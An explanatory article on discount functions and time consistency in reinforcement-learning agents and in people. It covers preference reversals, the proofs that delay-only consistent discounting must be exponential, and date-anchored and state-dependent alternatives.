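# Time consistency of exponential and hyperbolic discounting in artificial agents

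## Discount functions, plans and preference reversals

Time discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. A person discounts when she takes a smaller payment today over a larger one next year, and designers of artificial agents usually build discounting in deliberately so that the agent can compare rewards at different times. An agent's discount function specifies how much weight it gives a reward according to when the reward arrives. An agent is time consistent if the plan that is best by today's weights is still best by the weights of every later moment, provided that it learns nothing new in between. Some discount functions guarantee this, but with others an agent can settle on a plan on Monday and drop it on Tuesday even though the facts are as it expected.

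The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the standard discount function in 1937, and other economists adopted it almost at once. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) points out that Samuelson himself thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum discounted in this way. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards, uses the same formula.

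### An agent that adds up rewards

A reinforcement-learning agent works in steps. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Call the reward at the present step r₀, the next one r₁, and so on. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The size of γ sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks, as Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, note. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its face value.

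This sum has a convenient property. Everything after the first term equals γ times the sum that the agent will face one step later, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. That gives the Bellman equation, which in words (and leaving out the averaging over chance) is:

value now = reward now + γ × value at the next step.

An agent can therefore judge a long future by looking a single step ahead. This depends on the weights being powers of γ. If the weights were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, today's sum would be r₀ + r₁/2 + r₂/3 + …, and tomorrow's would be r₁ + r₂/2 + …. Turning tomorrow's sum into the tail of today's would require multiplying r₁ by 1/2 but r₂/2 by 2/3, so no single factor works for every term.

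### Three discount functions

Exponential discounting, also called geometric discounting, gives a reward at delay t the weight γᵗ, so each further step of delay multiplies the weight by γ. Economists often write δ instead of γ.

Hyperbolic discounting, the form psychologists favour, gives a reward delayed by time t the weight 1/(1+kt), where k is a positive number that sets the steepness. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

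Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives an immediate reward a weight of 1 and a reward at any later time t a weight of βδᵗ, with β below 1. It is exponential discounting with an extra penalty, β, on every delayed reward, and despite its name it is not a special case of the hyperbolic function. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the interests of later generations, and David Laibson applied it to a single person in 1997.

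| Discount function | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 10 | Delay 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.349 | 0.314 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.450 | 0.405 | 0.174 | 0.157 |

The ratios between neighbouring columns matter more than the weights themselves. For the hyperbolic agent, moving a reward from delay 0 to delay 1 halves its value, while moving it from delay 10 to delay 11 reduces its value by only a twelfth. For the exponential agent, the reduction is a tenth in both cases. For the quasi-hyperbolic agent, it is 55% on the first step and a tenth on every step after that. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) characterises exponential discounting as the family in which the relative weight of two rewards k steps apart is γᵏ, however far away the rewards are.

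At delay 11 the hyperbolic weight is far below the exponential one, but by delay 50 it is higher, at about 0.020 against 0.005, so the table does not rank the two functions by patience.

### Sixteen on Tuesday or thirty on Wednesday

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give the example of an agent that discounts with the weights 1/(1+t), where t is the delay in days. On Tuesday the agent will have to choose between receiving 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. It knows this on Monday, and the offer does not change overnight.

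| Day on which the agent compares | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | 30 |
| Tuesday | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 | 16 |

On Monday the agent plans to wait for the 30, but on Tuesday it takes the 16. Both rewards are now one day closer, which has doubled the weight on the 16, from 1/2 to 1, but raised the weight on the 30 by only half, from 1/3 to 1/2. A preference reversal is a switch like this one, in either direction, between a larger, later reward and a smaller, sooner one when both move by the same amount of time. On Monday, a naive agent wrongly assumes that it will stick to its plan, while a sophisticated agent predicts the switch and plans around it.

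If the agent can reconsider at any hour, it switches once the 16 is less than one seventh of a day away, or about three and a half hours, because the two values are equal at that point. The quasi-hyperbolic agent in the first table also reverses its preference. It values the smaller reward at 7.2 and the larger at 12.15 on Monday, then at 16 and 13.5 on Tuesday. However, it switches at a different time. Cheung (2024) observes in *Time Preference*, a short guide to measuring discounting, that a quasi-hyperbolic chooser prefers the larger reward until the smaller one is available immediately.

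An exponential agent facing the same choice compares 16γ with 30γ² on Monday. Dividing both by γ gives 16 and 30γ, the same values it compares on Tuesday, so its preference cannot change overnight. If γ is above 8/15, or about 0.53, it prefers to wait for the 30 on both days, and if γ is below that, it prefers the 16 on both days.

An exponential agent can also be impatient. With γ = 0.5, it assigns the same values on Tuesday as the hyperbolic agent, 16 and 15, and also chooses the option valued at 16. But it had already planned to do so on Monday, when the values were 8 and 7.5. An observer who saw only Tuesday's choice could not tell whether an agent was consistently impatient or had abandoned its plan. For this reason, Cheung warns that measures of people's impatience do not, on their own, predict lapses of self-control.

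### Delay and date

The reward of 16 is always dated Tuesday, but its delay, the time from the moment of choice to the reward, is one day on Monday and zero on Tuesday. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that people who discuss hyperbolic discounting focus too much on the shape of the curve and too little on whether its weights belong to delays or to dates.

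He illustrates the point with plans for his eight-year-old daughter. In 2008, he might discount at 10% a year up to 2015 and at 5% a year from 2015 to 2025, because he expects her to become less impatient as she grows up. Since the rate changes on a fixed date, in 2014 he will still want to apply 5% to the year after 2015, and so has no reason to revise the plan. He would have a reason if each year he applied 10% to the next seven years and 5% to the ten after those, because he would then discount the year after 2015 at 5% when planning in 2008 but at 10% when planning in 2014.

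The first policy is date-anchored discounting, in which each date keeps the same weight relative to other dates, no matter when the agent chooses. The second is sliding discounting, in which the agent reapplies the same function of delay each time it chooses. The agent choosing between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday uses sliding discounting. If it instead fixed Monday's weights to the calendar, 1/2 for Tuesday and 1/3 for Wednesday, it would again compare 8 with 10 on Tuesday, and it would wait. Its discount curve on Monday is the same under both policies. Rasmusen works through the same ambiguity for the function 1/(1+0.1t), whose first weights are 1, 0.91, 0.83 and 0.77, and shows that such a list of weights is not enough to tell whether an agent will be consistent.

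(Readers who go to Rasmusen's paper should know that he calls all date-anchored discounting "exponential", even when the yearly rate goes up and down. Most writers keep the word for a constant factor.)

With a constant discount factor, it makes no difference whether steps are counted from today or from a fixed date, because each step multiplies the weight by γ either way. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only sliding discount function that is time consistent. The agent must also use the same γ every day, a condition that Frederick and colleagues put in a footnote. Suppose an agent can have 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, and discounts with γ = 0.9 on Monday and γ = 0.5 on Tuesday. Its discounting is exponential on both days, but on Monday it plans to wait for the 30 (valued at 24.3, against 14.4 for the 16), and on Tuesday it takes the 16 (the 30 is then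 valued at 15).

### Two questions on one day, or one question on two days

Most of the evidence for preference reversals comes from experiments in which participants answer questions about two pairs of rewards in one sitting. A participant chooses between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31. Many people take the $100 in the first case and the $110 in the second. These answers concern different choices, so they don't show that anyone abandoned a plan. To show that, the researcher has to ask about the second pair again after 30 days.

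*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) distinguishes three properties of preferences. Preferences are stationary if, on a given day, the ranking of two payments depends on their amounts and the time between them, not on how far off they are. They are time invariant if the choice between payments at given delays ("today or tomorrow?") is the same whichever day it is made. They are time consistent if the choice between payments on given dates ("Tuesday or Wednesday?") is the same whichever day it is made. Any two of these properties imply the third.

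On Monday, the 16-or-30 agent prefers 16 that day to 30 on Tuesday (discounted values of 16 and 15), but it prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday (10 and 8), so its preferences are not stationary. Its discount weights depend only on delay, so it answers "today or tomorrow?" the same way on Tuesday as on Monday. It therefore takes the 16 on Tuesday and abandons its plan to wait. This time invariance holds by construction in an artificial agent with a fixed function of delay, but in people it is an assumption that can fail for ordinary reasons. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) gives the example of a teenager whose girlfriend has a birthday in three weeks. He prefers $100 now to $110 in four weeks, because he wants to buy her a present, but he prefers $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26. His answers look hyperbolic, but they reflect a date on the calendar, and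 he has no plan that he will later break.

A change of mind over time may also not show time inconsistency if something other than time has changed. Read and colleagues discuss a study of women who had decided against anaesthesia in childbirth but asked for it once labour became painful. Researchers have often cited the study as an example of hyperbolic discounting, but almost all the women who switched were first-time mothers, who may have underestimated the pain. If so, they were acting on new information, which is compatible with time consistency.

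### Humans and animals

Psychologists commonly describe both people and animals as hyperbolic discounters. In 1981, Richard Thaler asked people how much they would need later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, which imply yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, whereas an exponential discounter would have the same rate at every delay. For animals, Vanderveldt, Oliveira and Green (2016) conclude from a review in *Delay discounting* that a hyperbolic-family curve fits well across species.

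Hyperbolic discounting fits human choices less securely than its popularity suggests, and the fit is weakest on the point that matters most for time consistency, whether people switch to the sooner reward as it approaches. Read and colleagues followed 128 people over four Tuesdays and offered them choices such as £20 within a day or £21 in a week. In the first week, 47% took the immediate £20, while 38 or 39% took the sooner sum when both payments were further off, as is usually found when people make all their choices in one sitting. But as the dates approached, people switched about equally in both directions, with 44 switches to the sooner sum and 42 to the later one. In a second experiment, with 201 Americans, the counts were 19 and 20. Earlier studies of the same design had found opposite effects, with people in a drug-treatment programme becoming less patient as the date approached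 and business students becoming more patient.

Of the 117 students in Halevy's main experiment, 61 changed their answer about the same two dates when he asked again four weeks later. Of those 61, 25 had given perfectly stationary answers in the first session, so a single-session test would have classified them as consistent. *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (Janssens, Kramer and Swart, 2017) reports a field experiment in rural Nigeria in which 43.4% of participants violated time consistency but only 24.2% also violated stationarity. Those who violated time consistency alone had less access to credit and were losing more wealth, so a shortage of cash probably explains part of the switching.

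The curve may not measure attitudes to time at all. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, found nearly the same hyperbolic pattern in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. They suggest that people who find delayed payments hard to evaluate would make hyperbolic-looking mistakes even if their underlying discounting were exponential.

The animal evidence has a comparable problem. In the standard task, an animal chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one some seconds later, then waits for the next trial. Hayden (2016), in *Time discounting and time preference in animals*, argues that animals may not understand the wait after the reward, which would make them look much more impatient than they are. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, tested four rhesus monkeys and found that the hyperbolic parameter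 fitted to the standard task predicted their foraging poorly. Rats seem to behave more consistently across the two kinds of task. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* reports related departures from the best long-run strategy in both.

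## Why weights that depend only on delay must be exponential

Because the designer of an artificial agent can specify its discount function, a proof can settle whether the agent will keep to its plans. Suppose an agent values a plan by adding up its expected rewards, each multiplied by a positive weight that depends only on the reward's delay. The agent is then time consistent in every environment if and only if the weight at delay t is γᵗ for some positive constant γ.

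Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved this for a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time. A shorter proof needs only two equations.

### Two equations

D(s, t) is the weight the agent gives at time s to a reward arriving at time t. We set D(s, s) = 1, so that an immediate reward is not discounted.

Now take one reward at time u and another at a later time t, and let the agent compare them twice, first at some earlier time s and then at u. At s, one unit of reward at t is worth D(s, t)/D(s, u) units at u. At u, it is worth D(u, t) units. If these two exchange rates differed, someone could offer the agent a deal at a rate between them, and it would plan one thing at s and do another at u. Time consistency therefore requires

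D(s, t) = D(s, u) × D(u, t) whenever s ≤ u ≤ t.

If the weights depend only on delay, then moving both times by the same amount h makes no difference:

D(s, t) = D(s + h, t + h).

D(s, t) is then some function f of the delay t − s. Call the delay from s to u x, and the delay from u to t y. The consistency equation becomes

f(x + y) = f(x) × f(y).

For an agent that acts in steps, f(2) = f(1) × f(1), f(3) = f(2) × f(1), and so on, so f(n) = f(1)ⁿ. If we write γ for f(1), the weights are γⁿ, which is exponential in the delay n.

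In continuous time, the same equation makes f(1/2) the square root of γ and fixes the weight at every other rational delay. Irrational delays need a further assumption, because some extremely erratic functions also satisfy the equation. Requiring either that f be continuous or that no weight exceed 1 rules these out. The second requirement leaves only f(x) = e^(−λx) with λ ≥ 0.

*Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on training robots to handle objects, uses this derivation to justify a discount factor of γ = e^(−λh), where h is the length of one control step. If engineers double the number of control steps per second, they therefore have to replace γ with its square root (for instance, 0.99 with about 0.995), or the robot will discount each second more steeply than before.

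The hyperbolic function does not satisfy the equation. With k = 1, f(1) × f(1) is 1/4, but f(2) is 1/3. For quasi-hyperbolic discounting, f(1) × f(1) is β²δ² and f(2) is βδ². These are equal only if β is 1, which makes the function exponential, or 0, which makes the agent value only the present.

### Four kinds of discount function

*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) calls the consistency equation multiplicativity and the delay equation time homogeneity. A discount function can satisfy both equations, either one alone, or neither, so there are four cases.

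| Multiplicative | Depends on delay alone | Example of D(s, t) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | e^(−δ(t−s)) |
| Yes | No | ((b+s)/(b+t))^a |
| No | Yes | 1/(1+κ(t−s)) |
| No | No | 1/(1+k(s)(t−s)), where the steepness k changes with the time of choice |

With a = b = 1, the second row gives the date-anchored counterpart of a hyperbolic agent with κ = 1. At time 0, both agents use the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. At time 1, the hyperbolic agent uses the same weights again, while the date-anchored agent uses 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, which satisfy the consistency equation because 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

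Multiplicativity gives an agent a Bellman equation, in which value now equals reward now plus D(s, s+1) times value at the next step. Time homogeneity makes that factor the same at every step. Without it, the agent still has a Bellman equation, but its policy must take the time as an input. An agent with time homogeneity but not multiplicativity, such as the hyperbolic one, has no such equation. Ko and Huh have it aim for an equilibrium policy, from which its self at any one moment would not gain by deviating.

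The agents in *Decoupling Time and Risk* are date-anchored by construction, and therefore multiplicative. The designer fixes one list of weights d₀, d₁, d₂, … at the start, and at step s the agent divides every remaining weight by dₛ.

### Strotz's consumer

Strotz's own proof, which does not use the equation f(x + y) = f(x) × f(y), is about a consumer who has a stock of goods to use up by a final date and can reconsider his plan at any moment. Strotz puts effects that depend on the date, such as that of a birthday, into the utility of consumption on that date, and effects that depend on delay into a discount function λ.

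Marginal utility is the extra satisfaction from consuming a little more. The consumer's best plan equalises discounted marginal utility across dates, because otherwise he could gain by shifting some consumption from one date to another. How steeply his planned consumption rises or falls around a given date therefore depends on the proportional rate at which the discount function λ falls at that delay. When he replans later, every date is closer, so the rate at a shorter delay applies. He will keep to the old plan every time he replans only if λ falls at the same proportional rate at every delay, which makes it kᵗ for some constant k.

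Strotz calls this the "harmony case". In his example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same when judged in 1957 as when judged in 1956. He did not think most people were like this. He supposed that they start life overvaluing satisfactions close at hand, and that upbringing teaches them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate.

Towards the end of the paper, he drops the simple stock of goods and allows almost any utility and any constraints. For later choices to follow earlier plans in this setting, the weights used at one moment must be a positive multiple of the weights used at any other.

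### Lattimore and Hutter's test

Lattimore and Hutter's *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) turned that condition into an exact test for reinforcement-learning agents, without assuming that the weights depend on delay. Their *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013) gave a revised proof.

In Lattimore and Hutter's setup, a policy assigns an action to every possible history of actions, observations and rewards (each between 0 and 1), and the environment may respond to that history in any way, deterministic or random. At each step k, the agent has a list of weights, one for every step t at which a reward could arrive. The designer can change the list in any way from one step to the next. Lattimore and Hutter call the collection of lists a discount matrix. For an agent that restarts the weights 1/(1+t) at every step, the matrix begins as follows, with one row for each step at which the agent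 chooses.

| | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Reward at step 3 | Reward at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at step 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Weights at step 2 | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Weights at step 3 | – | – | 1 | 1/2 |

This matrix is sliding, because each row repeats the row above it one place further to the right.

A discount matrix is time consistent if, in every environment, the weights of any two steps pick out the same best policies for the part of the future that both steps still have ahead of them. Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 13 gives the test: a matrix is time consistent if and only if, for every step k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

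D(k, t) = αₖ × D(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

(Here D(k, k) need not be 1.) Dividing the second row of the table by the first gives 2, 3/2 and 4/3. These ratios differ, so the rows are not proportional and the agent is inconsistent.

One half of the proof is that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, because it multiplies every policy's value by that number.

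For the other half, suppose the row for step k is not a multiple of the first row. One row may give some date a positive weight while the other gives it zero. If the agent can then choose between nothing and a reward of 1 on that date, only the reward is best under the row with the positive weight, but both options are equally good under the other row, so the rows disagree about which policies are best. If the two rows have zeros on the same dates, there must be two dates, t₁ and a later t₂, whose weights have a different ratio in each row.

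Suppose the agent can choose between two paths. One gives a reward of r at t₁, the other gives a reward of 1 at t₂, and neither gives any other reward. The agent prefers the first path when r is larger than the weight on t₂ divided by the weight on t₁. This ratio differs between the two rows, so if r is halfway between the two ratios, the agent will choose one path under the weights of step 1 and the other under the weights of step k.

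For the 1/(1+t) agent with t₁ = 2 and t₂ = 3, the threshold is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 at step 1 and 1/2 at step 2. The midpoint between these thresholds is 7/12.

| Step of choice | Value of 7/12 at step 2 | Value of 1 at step 3 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/12 × 1/2 ≈ 0.29 | 1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 1 at step 3 |
| 2 | 7/12 × 1 ≈ 0.58 | 1 × 1/2 = 0.50 | 7/12 at step 2 |

Any r strictly between 1/2 and 2/3 would have worked. The 2011 proof instead uses r = 2/3, where the agent is indifferent at step 1 and prefers the earlier reward at step 2. The later proof is a more convincing account of broken plans because the agent has a strict preference at both steps, so the change can't come from how it breaks ties.

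Strotz's result follows in a few lines. In a sliding matrix, the step-2 weight on any date equals the step-1 weight on the date before it, so D(2, t+1) = D(1, t). If the matrix is also consistent, D(2, t+1) = α₂ × D(1, t+1). Putting these together,

D(1, t+1) = D(1, t)/α₂.

Each further step of delay divides the weight by the same number, α₂, so the discounting is exponential with γ = 1/α₂. Without the sliding assumption, the theorem allows many other functions, such as equal weights up to a fixed final date or weights that are a power of the date.

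Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, proved a counterpart in continuous time. An agent's tastes may change with age in his model, because he does not assume that the value of future consumption is a weight times a utility. The agent is consistent if and only if changing the date of decision multiplies the values it gives to all future consumption by the same factor, apart from added terms that do not depend on what it consumes. If the agent has a fixed utility function and weights that depend only on delay, those weights must again be exponential for it to be consistent.

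### Stationarity is a different requirement

Halevy's three properties lead to the same conclusion by a different argument. He proves that any two of them imply the third by shifting the dates of payments. Suppose that an agent's preferences are stationary and time invariant, and that on Monday it is indifferent between a smaller payment on Wednesday and a larger one on Friday. By time invariance, on Tuesday it is indifferent between the smaller payment on Thursday and the larger one on Saturday, because the delays are the same. By stationarity, it is still indifferent on Tuesday if both payments move a day earlier, back to Wednesday and Friday. The agent therefore ranks the original payments on Tuesday as it did on Monday, which makes it time consistent.

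This argument doesn't add up rewards, and it applies even to preferences that no discount function can represent. An agent whose weights depend only on delay is automatically time invariant, so it is time consistent exactly when it is stationary. Stationarity requires the ratio f(x + y)/f(x) to be the same for every x. At x = 0 the ratio is f(y), which again gives f(x + y) = f(x) × f(y), and therefore the exponential.

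*Robo-Dopamine* starts from this ratio condition and calls it "time-consistency", but the condition compares delays at a single moment, which is what Halevy calls stationarity. The label is harmless for an agent that reapplies one function of delay, but it would mislead anyone who used the condition to test an agent with date-anchored weights for time consistency.

Drouhin traces the mix-up to two derivations of exponential discounting. Strotz derived it from time consistency, Tjalling Koopmans derived it in 1960 from stationarity and additivity, and economists gradually confused the two results. Time consistency is a more plausible demand on a rational agent than stationarity, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds no intuitive appeal in stationarity but some in time consistency. In his example, an agent's preferences about wine violate stationarity, yet it never disagrees with its future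 self about whether to have wine on day 10.

### No discounting, and no future

An agent that does not discount (γ = 1) gives every reward a weight of 1. These weights pass both tests, since 1 × 1 = 1 and every row of the matrix is the same. But such an agent may have no best plan. Suppose it can stop at any step n and receive a reward of 1 − 1/n. Stopping one step later always gives a slightly larger reward, and never stopping gives none, so the agent has no best plan to stick to.

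Lattimore and Hutter avoid such cases by requiring that the remaining value approach zero over time, whatever policy the agent follows. They need the same restriction for hyperbolic discounting, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. When the discount weights have a finite sum, the requirement holds in every environment. Infinite sums don't cause the hyperbolic agent's reversals in the two-path environment, though, because each path contains a single reward.

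An agent that values only the present step, as a reinforcement-learning agent does when γ = 0, has weight 1 at delay 0 and weight 0 at every other delay. These weights satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) × f(y), but they fail the condition in Theorem 13, which requires the second row of weights to be a multiple of the first. The first row is 1, 0, 0, …, and the second has a 1 at step 2, where the first has a 0, so no multiple of the first row can equal the second. Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 definition requires each row to contain a positive weight on the present or some later step. This agent meets that requirement because its weight on the present step is always positive.

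Suppose the agent can take or leave a reward of 1 at step 2. At step 1 it is indifferent between the two, so a plan to leave the reward is among its best plans. At step 2 that plan is no longer best.

Whether this is inconsistency depends on how one treats ties. The agent never abandons a plan that it strictly preferred to the alternative, and always taking the largest immediate reward is a best policy under the weights of every step. So γ = 0 is consistent if consistency only requires that at least one best plan survive. Among functions of delay whose weights never rise, it is the only one that this weaker requirement adds. Any other such function gives a positive weight to delay 1, and if it isn't exponential, an offer like the one of 7/12 will produce a strict reversal.

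### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the agent ranks plans by an expected weighted sum of rewards. In Lattimore and Hutter's model, rewards can still depend on what came before, so the agent can prefer pizza to Chinese food but dislike eating pizza two nights running. The theorem does not cover an agent that judges a year by its worst day.

Exponential discounting does not guarantee time consistency for some agents that dislike risk. Suppose an agent discounts with γ = 0.5 and values an uncertain discounted total G at −ln(average of e^(−G)), a standard measure called entropic risk. Tomorrow it can take a certain reward of 1 or toss a coin for 4 or nothing. Today it halves these amounts, so the certain reward is worth 0.5 and the coin toss about 0.57, and it plans to toss the coin. Tomorrow the certain reward is worth 1 and the coin toss about 0.68, so it takes the certain reward.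 The agent changes its choice even though it has learned nothing new.

Discounting shrinks distant stakes, and this agent is less risk-averse when the stakes are small. Multiplying every reward by the same number can therefore change how it ranks plans, whereas the argument that exponential discounting is time-consistent relied on the ranking staying the same. *Decoupling Time and Risk* identifies entropic risk as one of several risk measures for which this scaling can change the ranking. The agents in that paper avoid the problem by judging every later choice by their original objective.

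Models also differ in how they handle the condition that the agent learns nothing new. Drouhin removes all uncertainty from his model, because a rational consumer whose income fluctuates will keep revising her spending, and an observer could not tell those revisions from inconsistency. Lattimore and Hutter instead define a policy over histories, so a plan already includes a response to each possible piece of news. An agent that plans to wait for 30 on Wednesday, but takes 16 on Tuesday after hearing that the payer is nearly bankrupt, may still be following its original policy.

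Consistency has to hold in every environment, so a single reversal shows that an agent is inconsistent, but a few kept plans are only weak evidence that it is consistent. For example, suppose the 1/(1+t) agent chooses between a reward r and a reward of 1 that arrives one step later. If r is ten steps away, the agent changes its mind during the next step only if r lies between about 0.909 and 0.917. A tester who compares its choice at ten steps with its choice when r is immediate will catch a reversal for any r between 0.5 and about 0.917. Simple tests like this are enough if the agent fits the additive model and has positive weights. If such an agent never reverses in any choice between two single rewards on fixed dates, its weights are proportional, and it will also keep its plans in complicated environments.

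## Consistent discounting that is not exponential

Exponential discounting is the only consistent kind when weights depend on delay alone. If weights may also depend on the date or the agent's age, then by Theorem 13 of Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can use any list of weights, one for each date, and remain consistent as long as it uses the same list at every step, apart from rescaling.

### Fixed lifetimes and growing horizons

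An agent with a fixed lifetime gives every reward up to some step m a weight of 1 and every later reward a weight of 0. Suppose the owner of a trading program will switch it off on 31 December, and the program counts every dollar earned before then equally. Its horizon is shorter in November than it was in March, but it has no reason to change its plans, because money earned in January never counted.

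An agent that always counts the next ten steps equally and ignores the rest also gives every reward a weight of one or zero, but its window moves. At step 1 it ignores a reward at step 11, and at step 2 it counts that reward in full, so it may drop the plan it made at step 1. A fixed lifetime avoids this, though Lattimore and Hutter see two drawbacks. The designer has to know the lifetime in advance, and it makes no sense to ask how the agent behaves in the very long run.

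Power discounting has neither drawback. It gives a reward at step t, counted from the agent's first step, the weight t^(−β), where β is above 1 and unrelated to the β of quasi-hyperbolic discounting. With β = 2, the first four weights are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, and each step keeps its weight as time passes. At step 10, the next step has 83% of the present step's weight, and by step 100 this rises to 98%.

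The agent's effective horizon therefore grows with its age. With β = 2, about half of the remaining weight at step t lies within the next t steps, or ten steps at step 10 and a thousand at step 1,000. For an exponential agent with γ = 0.9, half the remaining weight always lies within about the next seven steps.

A growing horizon helps an agent that has to explore. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines whose average payouts it does not know. Suppose trying an unfamiliar machine costs 1 and has a 1% chance of revealing a machine that pays 1 more on every later step. With γ = 0.9, all later steps together weigh nine times as much as the present one, so the trial has an expected benefit of 0.09 and the agent never makes it. With power discounting and β = 2, they weigh about t times as much as the present one at step t, so from about step 100 onwards, making the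 trial is better than never making it.

An exponential agent that has had bad luck with the best machine may never play it again. Its regret, the total shortfall compared with always playing the best machine, then grows in proportion to time. Lattimore and Hutter point out that with other algorithms, regret grows only with the logarithm of time. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and has a more far-sighted discount function can, under certain conditions, at least keep regret from growing in proportion to time.

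### The anchored hyperbola

The hyperbolic function becomes consistent if the designer ties it to a date. Let m be the time that has passed since some anchor date, such as the day the agent started running. The agent gives a reward at delay t the weight

1/(1 + k(t + m)).

Since t + m is the time from the anchor to the reward, each date keeps one weight for good. Dividing all the weights by the present one changes no choices and makes them easier to compare across ages. The weight at delay t is then (1 + km)/(1 + k(t + m)), which equals 1/(1 + k′t) with k′ = k/(1 + km). For k = 1 this gives:

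| Time since anchor, m | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 3 | k′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 1 | 10/11 | 5/6 | 10/13 | 1/10 |

The agent's weights form a hyperbola at every age, but the hyperbola's steepness k′ falls as the agent gets older, whereas a sliding hyperbolic agent keeps the same k at every age. The discount factor for a wait of one step, shown in the column for delay 1, rises from 1/2 towards 1, so the agent grows more patient. A sliding hyperbolic agent that could rewrite its own weights would have a reason to adopt these weights.

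At m = 0, the agent is offered 16 now or 30 one step later. It takes the 16, because the delayed 30 is worth 15 to it. At m = 1, it is offered the same choice again and waits for the 30, which is now worth 20 to it. The agent has not broken a plan, because the two offers concern different dates.

The usual proof that reinforcement learning converges to a single set of values for an endless task requires the one-step discount factor to stay below some bound less than 1, so it doesn't apply when the factor approaches 1. *Decoupling Time and Risk* therefore starts with tasks that have a known end and computes the best policy backwards from the last step. For endless tasks, its agents use their true discount weights up to a chosen horizon and then switch to exponential discounting.

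### Factors that depend on state and action

A discount factor can also depend on where the agent is and what it does. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, assigns a factor between 0 and 1 to each transition (a state, an action and the next state). The weight on a later reward is the product of the factors along the path to it, so factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 give a weight of 0.405. A factor of 0 marks the end of an episode, which lets White use the same formulation for tasks that end and tasks that continue forever.

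Multiplying along the path preserves the Bellman equation, with a local factor in place of γ:

value now = reward now + factor for this transition × value at the next state.

Suppose two plans share their first transition and differ afterwards. Before the transition, the agent multiplies both later values by the same factor and adds the same reward. After it, the agent compares the later values directly. If the factor is positive, the agent ranks the plans the same way both times. A factor of 0 makes the plans tie before the transition, as γ = 0 does. Each transition has its own factor, which does not change as the transition gets closer. By contrast, the sliding hyperbolic agent with k = 1 discounts the night between Tuesday and Wednesday by a factor of 2/3 when it plans on Monday and by 1/2 when it chooses on Tuesday.

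A consistent agent can still behave badly if its discount factors are in the wrong places. In one of White's examples, a taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver her. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and turns carry an extra penalty, which is larger with the passenger on board. With a factor of 0.1 at the moment of pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, the taxi found the best route, for a total of −7.7. With a factor of 0 at pickup, it ignored the turns it would need afterwards and scored −8. White then applied the factor of 0 whenever the taxi was at the pickup point with the passenger on board. Although the taxi followed one fixed policy and never changed its plan, it kept driving back there and never delivered her, because each return discounted all later penalties to zero.

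*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) derives a similar formula from seven axioms about rational preference. One axiom, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank any two follow-up policies the same way just before and just after it takes an action. Other axioms make the agent an expected-utility maximiser. Two expected-utility scales that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The utility of a plan before the action must therefore equal a constant plus a multiplier times its expected utility afterwards. The constant is the reward and the multiplier is the discount factor, and both can vary with the state and the action.

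These axioms allow the factor to be 1 or more at some steps, provided that what happens in the distant future matters less and less in the long run. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) cites a comparable result from economics, in which Stachurski and Zhang showed that Bellman's method still works with state-dependent factors if they are below 1 on average in the long run.

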